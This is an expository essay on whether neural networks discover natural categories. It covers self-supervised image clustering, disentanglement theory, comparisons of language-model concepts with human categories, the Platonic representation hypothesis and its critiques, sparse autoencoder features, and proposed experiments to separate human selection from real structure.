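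1. Make several altered versions of one photograph. Some are large crops that show most of the scene and others are small crops, and many have changed colors or some blur.
2. Feed only the large crops to the teacher and all the crops to the student. Each network outputs probabilities for thousands of unnamed groups.
3. Adjust the student's weights so that its output for one crop moves closer to the teacher's output for another crop of the same photograph.
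4. Set the teacher's weights to a slow running average of the student's.

The two networks could agree perfectly by giving the same output for every photograph. To prevent this, the designers adjust the teacher's outputs so that each photograph is assigned mostly to a few groups and no group dominates across photographs.

A small crop that shows only a dog's ear must therefore produce the same output as the whole dog. Since many dogs have similar ears, this probably makes the outputs for photographs of different dogs more similar. The network also learns to pick out objects to some extent. According to *Foundations and Models in Modern Computer Vision* (2025), maps of which parts of an image a DINO network weights most closely resemble outlines of the objects, though nobody had marked any outlines.

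*Unsupervised Image Classification with Adaptive Nearest Neighbor Selection and Cluster Ensembles* (Baydar and Akbas, 2025) measured how well clusters of DINOv2 embeddings match human classes. Baydar and Akbas trained 50 small classifiers on the embeddings to put each photograph in the same cluster as its near neighbors, then combined the results.

| Photographs | Number of human classes | Match |
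|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 10 | 99.2% |
| CIFAR-100 (varied objects and scenes) | 100 | 88.1% |
| CIFAR-100, with the classes merged | 20 | 74.2% |
| ImageNet (objects, with many breeds of dog) | 1,000 | 70.4% |

Random clusters would match about 0.1% of ImageNet, so this result is strong evidence that many human classes correspond to something in the photographs. Baydar and Akbas did help the method by supplying the number of classes, as is usual in this research, and by encouraging clusters of about equal size, which suits collections whose classes are about the same size.

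*Converge to Surprise* (2026) describes a method that starts from an untrained network and isn't told the number of classes. On a standard set of handwritten digits, it found an average of 10.1 clusters, and 97.9% of the images matched their labels. On photographs of ten types of clothing, it found an average of 11.2 clusters, but only 64.1% of the images matched. An algorithm can find nearly the same number of categories as people use and still group many of the images differently.

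### Thirty birds and thirty mammals

Rosch's critics could say that she had measured only people's ideas of birds. In *Vision Transformers for Zero-Shot Clustering of Animal Images*, Markoff, Bengtson and Ørsted (2026) came closer to measuring the birds themselves by using photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, 200 for each of 30 bird and 30 mammal species. They used DINOv3 to turn the photographs into embeddings, reduced these to two dimensions, and looked for dense regions without specifying how many to find.

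The algorithm found about 33 clusters for the birds and 37 for the mammals. If an ecologist gave each cluster one name, 94.6% of the clustered images would get the right species name. Three other networks, which had learned from images paired with text, did worse on average across the methods tested. One of them, BioCLIP 2, had learned from photographs labeled with the names of living things. So labels were not necessary for telling species apart, and may not have helped.

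Many of the mistakes make sense. Least weasels split into brown summer animals and white winter ones, and red junglefowl split partly by sex. Wolves often shared clusters with black-backed jackals. But raccoons split partly by whether the camera had used infrared, and when the researchers asked for smaller clusters, wolves standing in snow formed their own group. The network has no information indicating that an ecologist cares about the wolf and not the snow.

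The number of clusters also depended heavily on the method. A different algorithm found 256 clusters of birds in the same flattened embeddings. Real cameras photograph common species far more often than rare ones, and when Markoff and colleagues allowed between 20 and several thousand pictures per species, the original algorithm found about 415 clusters of birds. Raising the minimum size of a cluster to 150 images brought this down to 36, but most images of birds with fewer than 150 pictures then counted as outliers. (The flattening adds another difficulty, since it expands dense clusters and contracts sparse ones, so some of the gaps may come from the projection.)

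These results still support the view that species are discovered, because no setting of an algorithm could sort thousands of photographs by species if the species looked alike. They are much weaker evidence that nature determines the number of groups.

### The photographer and the crop

People also influence the categories of a network trained without labels. Photographers usually take pictures of whole, named things, and seldom of an arbitrary region such as half a dog and part of a fence. Even the animals in the wildlife pictures had been cut out by a detector that people had trained to find them. DINOv2's makers collected 142 million images partly by searching the web for images similar to those in existing collections, including ImageNet. *CLUBench* (2026) notes a similar overlap for other networks, whose training images include some of the popular datasets for testing clustering.

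The alterations matter even more. If a network must give the same output after somebody changes a photograph's colors, it will tend to place ripe tomatoes near unripe ones. If it must ignore mirror reflection, it will have trouble separating left-hand gloves from right-hand ones. The designers choose which differences between photographs shouldn't count, even though they never say what a tomato is. Davis gives this role to purposes.

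Some photographs can be correctly grouped in more than one way. *CoTeMIC* (2026) uses 1,756 pictures of flowers that people have sorted both into 40 species and into five colors. A yellow primrose belongs with a white primrose when sorted by species and with a yellow dandelion when sorted by color. For this reason, Zhao (2025), in *Interpretable Text-Guided Image Clustering via Iterative Search*, calls clustering without further information "an ill-posed problem" and proposes letting users describe in words what they want to compare. In *In-Context Clustering with Large Language Models* (2025), a model sorts the same images by object, color or texture, depending on the instruction.

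### What unlabeled data cannot settle

Francesco Locatello and colleagues proved in 2019 that no collection of images, however large, is enough to identify the correct features without built-in assumptions. Their theorem concerns *disentanglement*, the attempt to recover the separate factors that produced the data.

Suppose a computer draws squares that vary in size, s, and brightness, b. The two are independent, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, in suitable units. Someone could instead describe the same squares with two mixed factors:

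u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent, with the same bell curves. The probability density of a square is proportional to e^(−(s² + b²)/2), and s² + b² = u² + v², so the formula looks the same in either description. Both descriptions produce the same pictures equally often, so no number of pictures could show that the computer was using size and brightness rather than u and v.

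Locatello and colleagues proved that independent continuous factors always have infinitely many alternatives of this kind, in which every new factor depends on all the old ones. They also trained more than 12,000 models and found no method that reliably recovered the intended factors without labels to guide the choice of model. Because the two descriptions of the squares make the same predictions, this case is more like Alice and Bob recording different observables than like Goodman's riddle.

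The theorem doesn't rule out finding clusters. Switching from s and b to u and v only rotates the space, which leaves every distance unchanged. But some other alternatives stretch the space unevenly, which can split a cluster.

Later researchers have mostly studied which assumptions are enough to recover the underlying factors. In 2020 Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues showed that the factors can be recovered, up to simple changes, if another observed variable, such as time or a label, shifts their distributions in sufficiently varied ways. In 2021 Julius von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, self-supervised training on altered images isolates whatever the alterations leave unchanged. Under those conditions, designers determine what the network recovers by choosing the alterations.

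The most encouraging result for clusters, from Bohdan Kivva and colleagues in 2022, needs neither labels nor altered copies. If the hidden factors form a set of bell-shaped clusters, and the process that turns them into images is made of straight-line pieces and loses no information, the data determine the factors up to shifting, rotating and stretching. The clusters themselves help to fix the features, but both conditions still have to be assumed.

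### When the data are words

A language model learns by predicting words in text that people have written, so human categories are already in its data. It can learn to group robins with sparrows because people call both of them birds in millions of sentences. If its categories match people's, that is good evidence that the categories can be recovered from the way people talk, but much weaker evidence that they reflect similarities among the birds themselves.

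The agreement between models' clusters and human categories is also far from complete. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) took 1,049 items in 34 categories from the classic studies by Rosch and by McCloskey and Glucksberg. They grouped the embeddings of these words in more than 40 language models into as many clusters as there were human categories. Adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match, averaged about 0.45 for the models' input embeddings and about 0.55 at each model's best layer. BERT-large, a small model from 2018, scored 0.60 and matched or beat models a hundred times its size. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that learn from which words occur near each other, did about as well as modern models. The broad groupings therefore seem easy to learn from text.

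Typicality was harder to find. Shani and colleagues measured how close each item's embedding was to that of its category's name, such as "robin" to "bird", and compared this with people's ratings of how typical the item was. The correlation was below 0.2 for most models. The low correlations may partly result from the test, because the embedding of the word "bird" needn't be near the average of the embeddings for robins, sparrows and penguins.

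They also compared how efficiently people and models group the items, with the score

L = I(X;C) + β × D

Here I(X;C) is the number of bits of information a group gives about which item is meant, and D is the average squared distance from an item to the center of its group. Clusters from every model scored lower, which is better, than the human categories. Shani and colleagues conclude that models compress aggressively, while people keep an "inefficient" richness that supports flexible reasoning.

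The claim about people may be right, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The clustering algorithm works by reducing D in the model's embeddings. Human categories weren't chosen to be compact in that space, so they would probably have a higher D even if the model's concepts were very like ours.

Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, gave models less help. They trained a classifier on embeddings from BERT and another early model, ELMo, to decide only whether a phrase was a named entity, a group that includes people, places, dates and numbers. The classifier had to do this by sorting phrases into 32 unlabeled subgroups, which the researchers then compared with human categories. On a scale from 0 to 1, ELMo's subgroups matched the human category of persons at 0.81, while BERT's matched dates at 0.70 but mixed people with countries and nationalities. Neither model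 scored above 0.03 on laws, events or languages. Both also separated numbers up to about seven from larger ones, whereas the human scheme separates cardinal numbers like "three" from ordinals like "third".

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on about 4,442 words. Models that had learned only from text failed to recover the sensory and movement-related features of concepts.

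### The odd one out

Researchers can compare people with networks without using category names by asking each which of three things is the odd one out. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) explains that the third object supplies the context for comparing the other two. People shown a tomato, milk and a table might pair the tomato with the milk, because both are food. If wine replaces the table, they might pair the milk with the wine.

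A network can do the same task if we multiply embeddings together. Suppose one dimension records how much something counts as food, including drinks, and another records how much it counts as a drink. The tomato is (2, 0), milk is (2, 1), wine is (2, 2) and the table is (0, 0). We score a pair by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. Among the tomato, milk and the table, the tomato and milk score 4 and the table scores 0 with either, so the table is the odd one out. Among the tomato, milk and wine, the tomato is the odd one out, because milk and wine score 6 and the tomato scores only 4 with each.

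*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2024) compares 4.7 million human answers about 1,854 objects with 20 million answers calculated from VGG-16, a network that had learned from ImageNet's labels. It looks for a small set of dimensions that predicts each set of answers, and finds 68 for people and 70 for the network. The similarities between objects for people correlated at 0.55 with those for the network.

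The dimensions differed more than this suggests. Most of the human ones concerned what things are, such as food or animals. The network's more often concerned appearance, such as being round, green or stringy, or a mixture of the two. Even its closest match to the human dimension for animals gave low scores to some animals and high scores to cages and wire mesh, presumably because photographs of animals often contain them. Four other networks also leaned toward appearance, though one that had learned from captions did so less.

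Language models seem to come closer to human categories. Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million odd-one-out answers about the same 1,854 objects from a text-only model and one that also takes images. The answers yielded 66 dimensions, and the objects formed groups much like those in human judgments. Xinhua (2025) reports that models that take images matched people's choices better than text-only ones. All these models were trained on a great deal of human writing, so "naturally" in the paper's title means only that they weren't trained on this task.

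People also disagree with one another. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) uses this disagreement to estimate that no model could predict more than about 68% of individual choices, compared with 33% by guessing. The language models it tested fell short of that limit.

### Broad categories need more help

Networks that learn from images alone are better at finding narrow categories whose members look alike than broad ones whose members don't. Baydar and Akbas found that their method's groupings of the same photographs matched 100 narrow classes better than 20 broad ones, though having fewer groups usually makes the task easier. One broad class, "outdoor scenes", combines clouds, forests, mountains and the sea. When they specified which training photographs belonged together, without naming the classes, the match for the 20 broad classes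 rose from 70.6% to 97.1%. The embeddings already held enough information to separate the broad classes, but not enough to show that these were the groups people wanted.

In 2025 Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues compared networks with people at several levels of abstraction, from fine distinctions to very broad ones, and found that standard image networks didn't capture every level. They trained a model to imitate human odd-one-out choices and used its answers to retrain other networks, whose judgments then matched people's more closely. This shows that human judgments can reorganize an embedding, but not that an embedding would reach that organization without them.

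A network may need very little guidance to form human categories. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained networks to sort ImageNet images into only a few very broad classes. To make the classes, they took another network's embeddings of the images and split the images in half along each of the three directions in which the embeddings varied most, giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 classes. Networks trained on these eight classes matched human similarity judgments better than networks trained on the usual 1,000, and better than every large image model in the comparison, including DINOv3. Training on about eight classes with about 1% of the images still gave a better match than training on 1,000 classes with all of the images.

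The eight classes that worked best came from CLIP, a network that learned from captions, so human words had already shaped them. But Mehta and Bonner saw similar trends when they took the classes from DINOv3, which was trained without labels. This suggests that broad divisions are present in such a network, even if they don't dominate its distances. Splitting the images by raw pixels worked badly.

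They also defined eight classes by hand, using three distinctions: natural or artificial, small enough to hold or larger, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes also matched human similarity judgments better than those trained on 1,000 classes, though not quite as well as those trained on CLIP's eight. Each photograph's label carried only three bits of information, and none of the labels was "animal" or "food".

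## Whether different neural networks arrive at the same representation

If neural networks with different designs and training data place the same things close together, the simplest explanation is that those things really are alike. Similarly, if two surveyors map an island separately with different instruments and their maps agree, the best explanation is usually that both have drawn the real coast. The natural abstraction hypothesis, which Wentworth supports, predicts this kind of agreement between neural networks.

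But the surveyors' agreement would mean much less if both had traced the same old map. The argument therefore depends on how closely the networks agree and how independent they are.

### Counting shared neighbors

Huh et al. (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of things. On this view, a photograph and its caption are two shadows of one scene, and networks that learn from either should represent the scene in the same way.

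Huh and colleagues compare two networks by checking which items each one places close together. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because each network has its own dimensions. For each item, they find the k nearest neighbors in each network, count how many appear on both lists, and divide by k. The score is the average of this fraction over all items.

This invented example uses five photographs and their captions. For simplicity, each network places the items along a line, and k is 2.

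| Item | Position in image network | Nearest two | Position in language network | Nearest two | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuna | 0 | dolphin, dog | 0 | dolphin, dog | 2 |
| Dolphin | 1 | tuna, dog | 4 | dog, cow | 1 |
| Dog | 5 | cow, dolphin | 5 | dolphin, cow | 2 |
| Cow | 7 | dog, truck | 7 | dog, dolphin | 1 |
| Truck | 10 | cow, dog | 12 | cow, dog | 2 |

The networks share 8 of 10 neighbors, so the score is 0.8. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because two random lists of two from the other four items would share half their entries on average. The score also ignores most distances, so moving the truck from 12 to 1,000 in the language network would not change any list of neighbors.

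Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks by how much they agreed on the ten nearest neighbors of each of 1,000 photographs of places. The networks that did well on more of 19 image-classification tasks agreed with one another more than the weaker ones did. They then compared vision networks with language models on 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors for the captions matched a vision network's neighbors for the images.

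The highest score was only about 0.16, meaning the networks shared fewer than two of an item's ten neighbors. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the gap between this score and a perfect one is noise or a major difference between the networks.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three reasons to expect more agreement as networks improve. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks can express more solutions, so they are more likely to reach the best one. Networks also tend to find simple solutions, and this tendency may be stronger in larger networks.

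The second reason assumes there is a single best representation. The third assumes the networks share a standard of simplicity, but Goodman's speakers of "green" and "grue" show that two learners may not.

The first reason has the best support. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) built a small world from the coordinates of 5,075 cities and trained networks on seven geometric tasks about them. Networks trained on different single tasks arranged the cities differently, but networks that each learned several tasks arranged them similarly, even when they shared no tasks. Since Park knew the world exactly, this is good evidence that varied tasks can push networks toward one geometry. But all the tasks concerned the same coordinates, and people had decided that coordinates were what mattered.

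Huh and colleagues also describe an idealized world in which convergence follows mathematically. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occur close together from random pairs. Under certain conditions, the similarity it gives to a and b is, up to a constant,

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))]

Pointwise mutual information is the logarithm of Yudkowsky's ratio of actual to expected frequency. Suppose a tenth of scenes contain a dog, a tenth contain a leash and a twentieth contain both. Dogs and leashes then occur together five times as often as they would by chance. If captions mention every dog and every leash, a network trained on captions will learn the same ratio as one trained on photographs.

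Real captions leave things out. If people mention the leash in only a fifth of the scenes with a dog, because it seems obvious, but always mention it when there is no dog, the ratio in the captions falls to about 1.7. The proof requires each kind of observation to preserve all the information about an event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that photographs and sentences don't, but they found that longer, more detailed captions increased agreement.

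In a further test, on colors, networks that learned which colors occur together in images, or which color words occur together in text, arranged colors in roughly the way people perceive them. The result is striking, but the images came from cameras designed for human eyes.

### Near neighbors and exact distances

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity between networks' representations rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Wide networks have long embeddings, which can look similar by chance when there are few samples. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, so deeper networks have more chances of matching by chance.

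To correct for this, they shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the images, repeated the whole comparison many times, and noted the score that only 5% of the shuffles exceeded. If that threshold is t and the real score is s, the corrected score is

(s − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if s is below t. With invented figures, a score of 0.40 and a threshold of 0.30 give 0.10/0.70, or about 0.14.

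Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language networks. Before correction, one common global measure, which compares the similarities between all pairs of items, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. The correction reduced this to 0.45, but the correlation for shared neighbors stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are coming to agree on which things are near each other, but not on the distances between them. They call this the *Aristotelian representation hypothesis*, after Plato's student Aristotle, who wrote about relations.

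Even the agreement on neighbors depends on how many items the collection contains. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated the test with much larger collections, and the score for a vision network and a language model fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both networks may pick the only other car as a car's neighbor, but in a large one, the vision network can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. Pairs of networks that both used images, or both used text, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

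The original agreement could be real despite the drop. When Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbors, instead of the nearest ten items, agreement stayed stable. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *From Plato to Aristotle* that an item's ten nearest neighbors are much closer to it in a collection of millions than in a collection of a thousand, so the larger test requires finer agreement. They also think Gröger and colleagues dismissed global agreement too soon. The correction for picking the best layer can itself remove the trend, and when Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, the trend ran in the same direction as before. They consider global convergence an open question.

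The measures differ mainly in strictness. Two networks that agree on every distance must also agree on every neighbor, but the reverse isn't true, as the truck at 1,000 shows. Huh and colleagues claimed the strictest kind of agreement, but their main evidence was for a much weaker kind. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that agreement weakens steadily as researchers require a closer match between similarities, and that the advantage of larger networks also fades.

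Vision and language networks also show some agreement on finer distinctions. Koepke and colleagues took photographs from ImageNet, with captions of up to 500 words, and compared how networks ranked the similarities within a single class. Vision and language networks agreed 77% to 85% as much as two vision networks did. However, Google's Gemini model had written the captions from the images, so the text already contained information that one vision system had extracted. Agreement stopped increasing once captions reached 100 to 250 words.

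Koepke and colleagues also tested whether better language models still agree more with vision networks. On tests of reasoning and general knowledge, recent models no longer followed the trend that Huh and colleagues found, but the trend partly continued on two tests closer to plain text prediction. So the prediction that agreement will keep rising has weaker support than it did in 2024, at least for images and text.

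### Translation without a dictionary

The most impressive evidence for a shared geometry covers only text. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated one network's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both networks.

If we have two unlabeled maps of the same towns, one rotated by an unknown angle, we can sometimes still match the towns. When the towns form a lopsided pattern, like the lumpy ball of colors, only one rotation will line the maps up, and it shows which dots represent the same town.

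Jha and colleagues' method, *vec2vec*, learns to convert embeddings from both networks into a shared space and back out again. Training imposes three main requirements:

1. A second network, acting as a detective, should be unable to tell translated embeddings from real ones.
2. Translating an embedding into the other space and back should return the original.
3. Texts that were similar before translation should still be similar afterward.

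Each network supplied embeddings of a million different passages. To test the result, the researchers translated the embedding of a new passage and looked for the closest match among 8,192 embeddings from the other network. For networks with different underlying designs, the closest match came from the right passage 82% to 100% of the time with translation and almost never without it.

This is much stronger than sharing one or two neighbors in ten. The method would not work if the two embedding spaces had unrelated shapes. But Jha and colleagues claim a universal geometry only for networks with the same type of data and the same training objective. The results were worse on medical records, where the method found the right match between 1% and 60% of the time for networks with different designs. They were also worse with CLIP, which had also learned from images, where accuracy ranged from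 almost zero to 72%. The training was unstable, so the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

Three of the networks were built on the same earlier model, BERT, and their embeddings matched almost perfectly before any translation. A shared origin can therefore produce nearly complete agreement by itself, which is a good reason to be careful with other comparisons.

### Molecules, materials and proteins

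People's choices affect captions and photographs more than they affect how atoms attract one another. Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, compared 59 networks that represent molecules, materials or proteins. Some took in a molecule as a string of letters and symbols, and others as the 3D positions of its atoms.

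Networks with these different inputs represented small molecules more similarly than any vision and language networks in Huh and colleagues' work represented their data. The representations of protein networks were even more alike, whether the networks had learned from sequences or from folded shapes. The better a network predicted a material's energy, the more its representation resembled that of the best network.

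This is better evidence than photographs and captions provide, because chemists can't make two molecules behave alike by describing them alike. It still isn't independent of people, since many of the networks learned to predict energies and forces from simulated data and may share the simulations' assumptions. Predicting the same energies accurately may also alone give networks some reason to represent materials similarly. The string for a molecule and its atomic positions also contain much of the same information, at least for the small, stable molecules in this test.

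The networks' similarities depended more on their training data than on their design. When Edamadaka and colleagues gave them structures very unlike those in their training data, nearly all the networks produced similar representations that contained little information. By some global measures, these representations were more alike than those of familiar structures, even though the networks' predictions were worse, so networks can evidently have similar representations because they all leave out the same information.

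*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) similarly finds the strongest agreement between language models on hard problems, where their reasoning fails.

### Taking an embedding apart

Two networks could arrange animals in the same way without containing the same concepts. To look for concepts inside a network, researchers often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a second, smaller network that rebuilds each embedding from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. If x is the embedding, the autoencoder finds

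x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed starting point, each d is a direction in the embedding space, and each f is zero or a positive number for how active that feature is. Training rewards rebuilding the embedding accurately and either penalizes total activity or limits how many features can be active. Researchers then look at the inputs that activate a feature to guess what it stands for. They hope that these features are the network's own concepts, and that they make up embeddings much as elements make up compounds.

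Leask (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether the features a sparse autoencoder finds form a unique and complete list of basic units. The first test put features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some improved the smaller autoencoder, so its list had been incomplete, and others could replace features it already had. The second test trained another autoencoder on the directions the first had found. Many features turned out to be combinations of others, so they weren't basic units.

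To see why this happens, suppose an embedding has one direction for sea animals, (1, 0), and one for mammals, (0, 1), with dolphins at (1, 1). An autoencoder with two features can rebuild a dolphin by setting both to 1, for a total activity of 2. With a third feature that points straight at dolphins, it can use that one alone, with an activity of √2, or about 1.4. A penalty on activity therefore favors a separate dolphin feature if dolphins are common enough to justify using a feature on them. Whether "dolphin" is a basic unit then depends partly on how many features the researcher allows.

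Even autoencoders with the same number of features can learn different ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same language model and data, changing only the random starting values. When the autoencoders had about 131,000 features for one part of Llama 3 8B, they shared only 30% of them. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating such a list of features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than as the features the model truly uses.

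The missing 70% may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that the features that reappear carry most of the information needed to rebuild embeddings and predict text. The unstable ones have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare, superficial patterns. Different autoencoders may also find the same plane but use different axes within it, as someone could describe squares by size and brightness or by two mixtures of them.

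These results show that a geometry, and the clusters in it, can be stable without determining a unique list of concepts. This is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to read a network's concepts off its features, but much less so for someone who thinks concepts are regions of a space. The results don't show that different networks arrive at different representations, because the autoencoders were applied to the same network.

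### Copying from the same map

Shared data could explain much of the agreement between networks. Language models learn from overlapping collections of web pages, books and code. Vision networks learn largely from photographs that people chose to take and post online. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges that today's large models can't be trained on completely independent data, and that separating the effects of shared data from those of a shared world is an open problem.

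Adding more kinds of data may not remove this difficulty. A camera records roughly the wavelengths that people can see, and a medical scan shows what doctors wanted to look at. A network trained on every existing dataset would still learn about the world as people have recorded it.

A defender of convergence can reply that people choose what to record but not what the recording will show. A photographer decides to photograph dogs, but doesn't decide that a dog with one drooping ear usually has another. Instruments also regularly produce results that their builders didn't expect. This reply works well for the similarities among dogs, but less well for the divisions between dogs and everything else, because photographers leave out most of what lies between the things they have names for.

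Similarities between language models may also reflect how people use words. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) compared how four models group words. Three clearly grouped words on related topics, but only one clearly grouped true synonyms that look different. Words on one topic often appear together in text, so this pattern fits shared word statistics better than a shared grasp of meaning, though it isn't decisive.

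Shared design is another possible cause. *Convergence Without Understanding* also reports that untrained language models, whose weights are random, resemble one another more than trained ones do. Part of the agreement among language models therefore can't come from training. But shared design doesn't easily explain agreement between representations of photographs and captions. Two untrained language models may agree because they receive the same words and preserve the similarities among those words, but a photograph shares no words with its caption.

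Networks might also converge because researchers give them similar goals and favor similar designs. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that people often try to build systems that perform as humans do, and that they favor designs that run well on existing hardware.

Even perfect agreement between networks wouldn't tell us what they represent. If two networks both group wolves with snowy fields, they might be representing wolves, snow, or anything that is either a wolf or snow. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures of similarity can't solve it. Counting shared neighbors can show that two networks group the same things together, but not what the group stands for.

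*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but finds no good reason to infer a Platonic reality from this. In Huh and colleagues' mathematics, the networks converge on the probabilities of events in the world. A probability distribution over events isn't a representation, so it is odd to say that representations converge on it. This is a fair objection to the wording, but it does little to weaken the main idea, which requires only that the networks represent the same probabilities.

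### Separating the explanations

A better experiment would change one possible cause at a time. Researchers could leave cameras, underwater microphones and chemical sensors at random places in the sea, recording on a fixed schedule. They would train a separate network on each sensor's data, without adding labels, cropping the pictures or removing dull ones. They could then test the networks on pairs of recordings from the same place and moment, as researchers now do with photographs and captions.

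If human selection explains most of the agreement, these networks should agree much less than networks trained on the web, even when all have plenty of data. If the camera network and the microphone network both separate dolphins from tuna, that would be much harder to attribute to photographers' choices. The sensors would have to pick up enough about both animals, or we could learn nothing from a failure to agree. The test should also include some pairs of networks with different designs and tasks, and untrained networks for comparison.

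Researchers should also test what happens when only the world changes, which they can do in a simulation like Park's. They could create one sea where animals fall into separate groups and another where the same features vary evenly. If networks found the same groups in both seas, the groups would have to come from the networks or their training.

Differences in scale need a separate test. Physicists describe light sometimes as rays and sometimes as waves, depending on the purpose, and they need ideas from both near the bright lines where rays bunch together. Networks that learn about the world at different scales might likewise need different concepts, without either being wrong. Researchers could train one network on the motions of individual molecules in a gas and another on readings from pressure gauges on its container. If the first came to represent temperature without being trained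 to, that would suggest that temperature is more than a convenience for creatures of our size.
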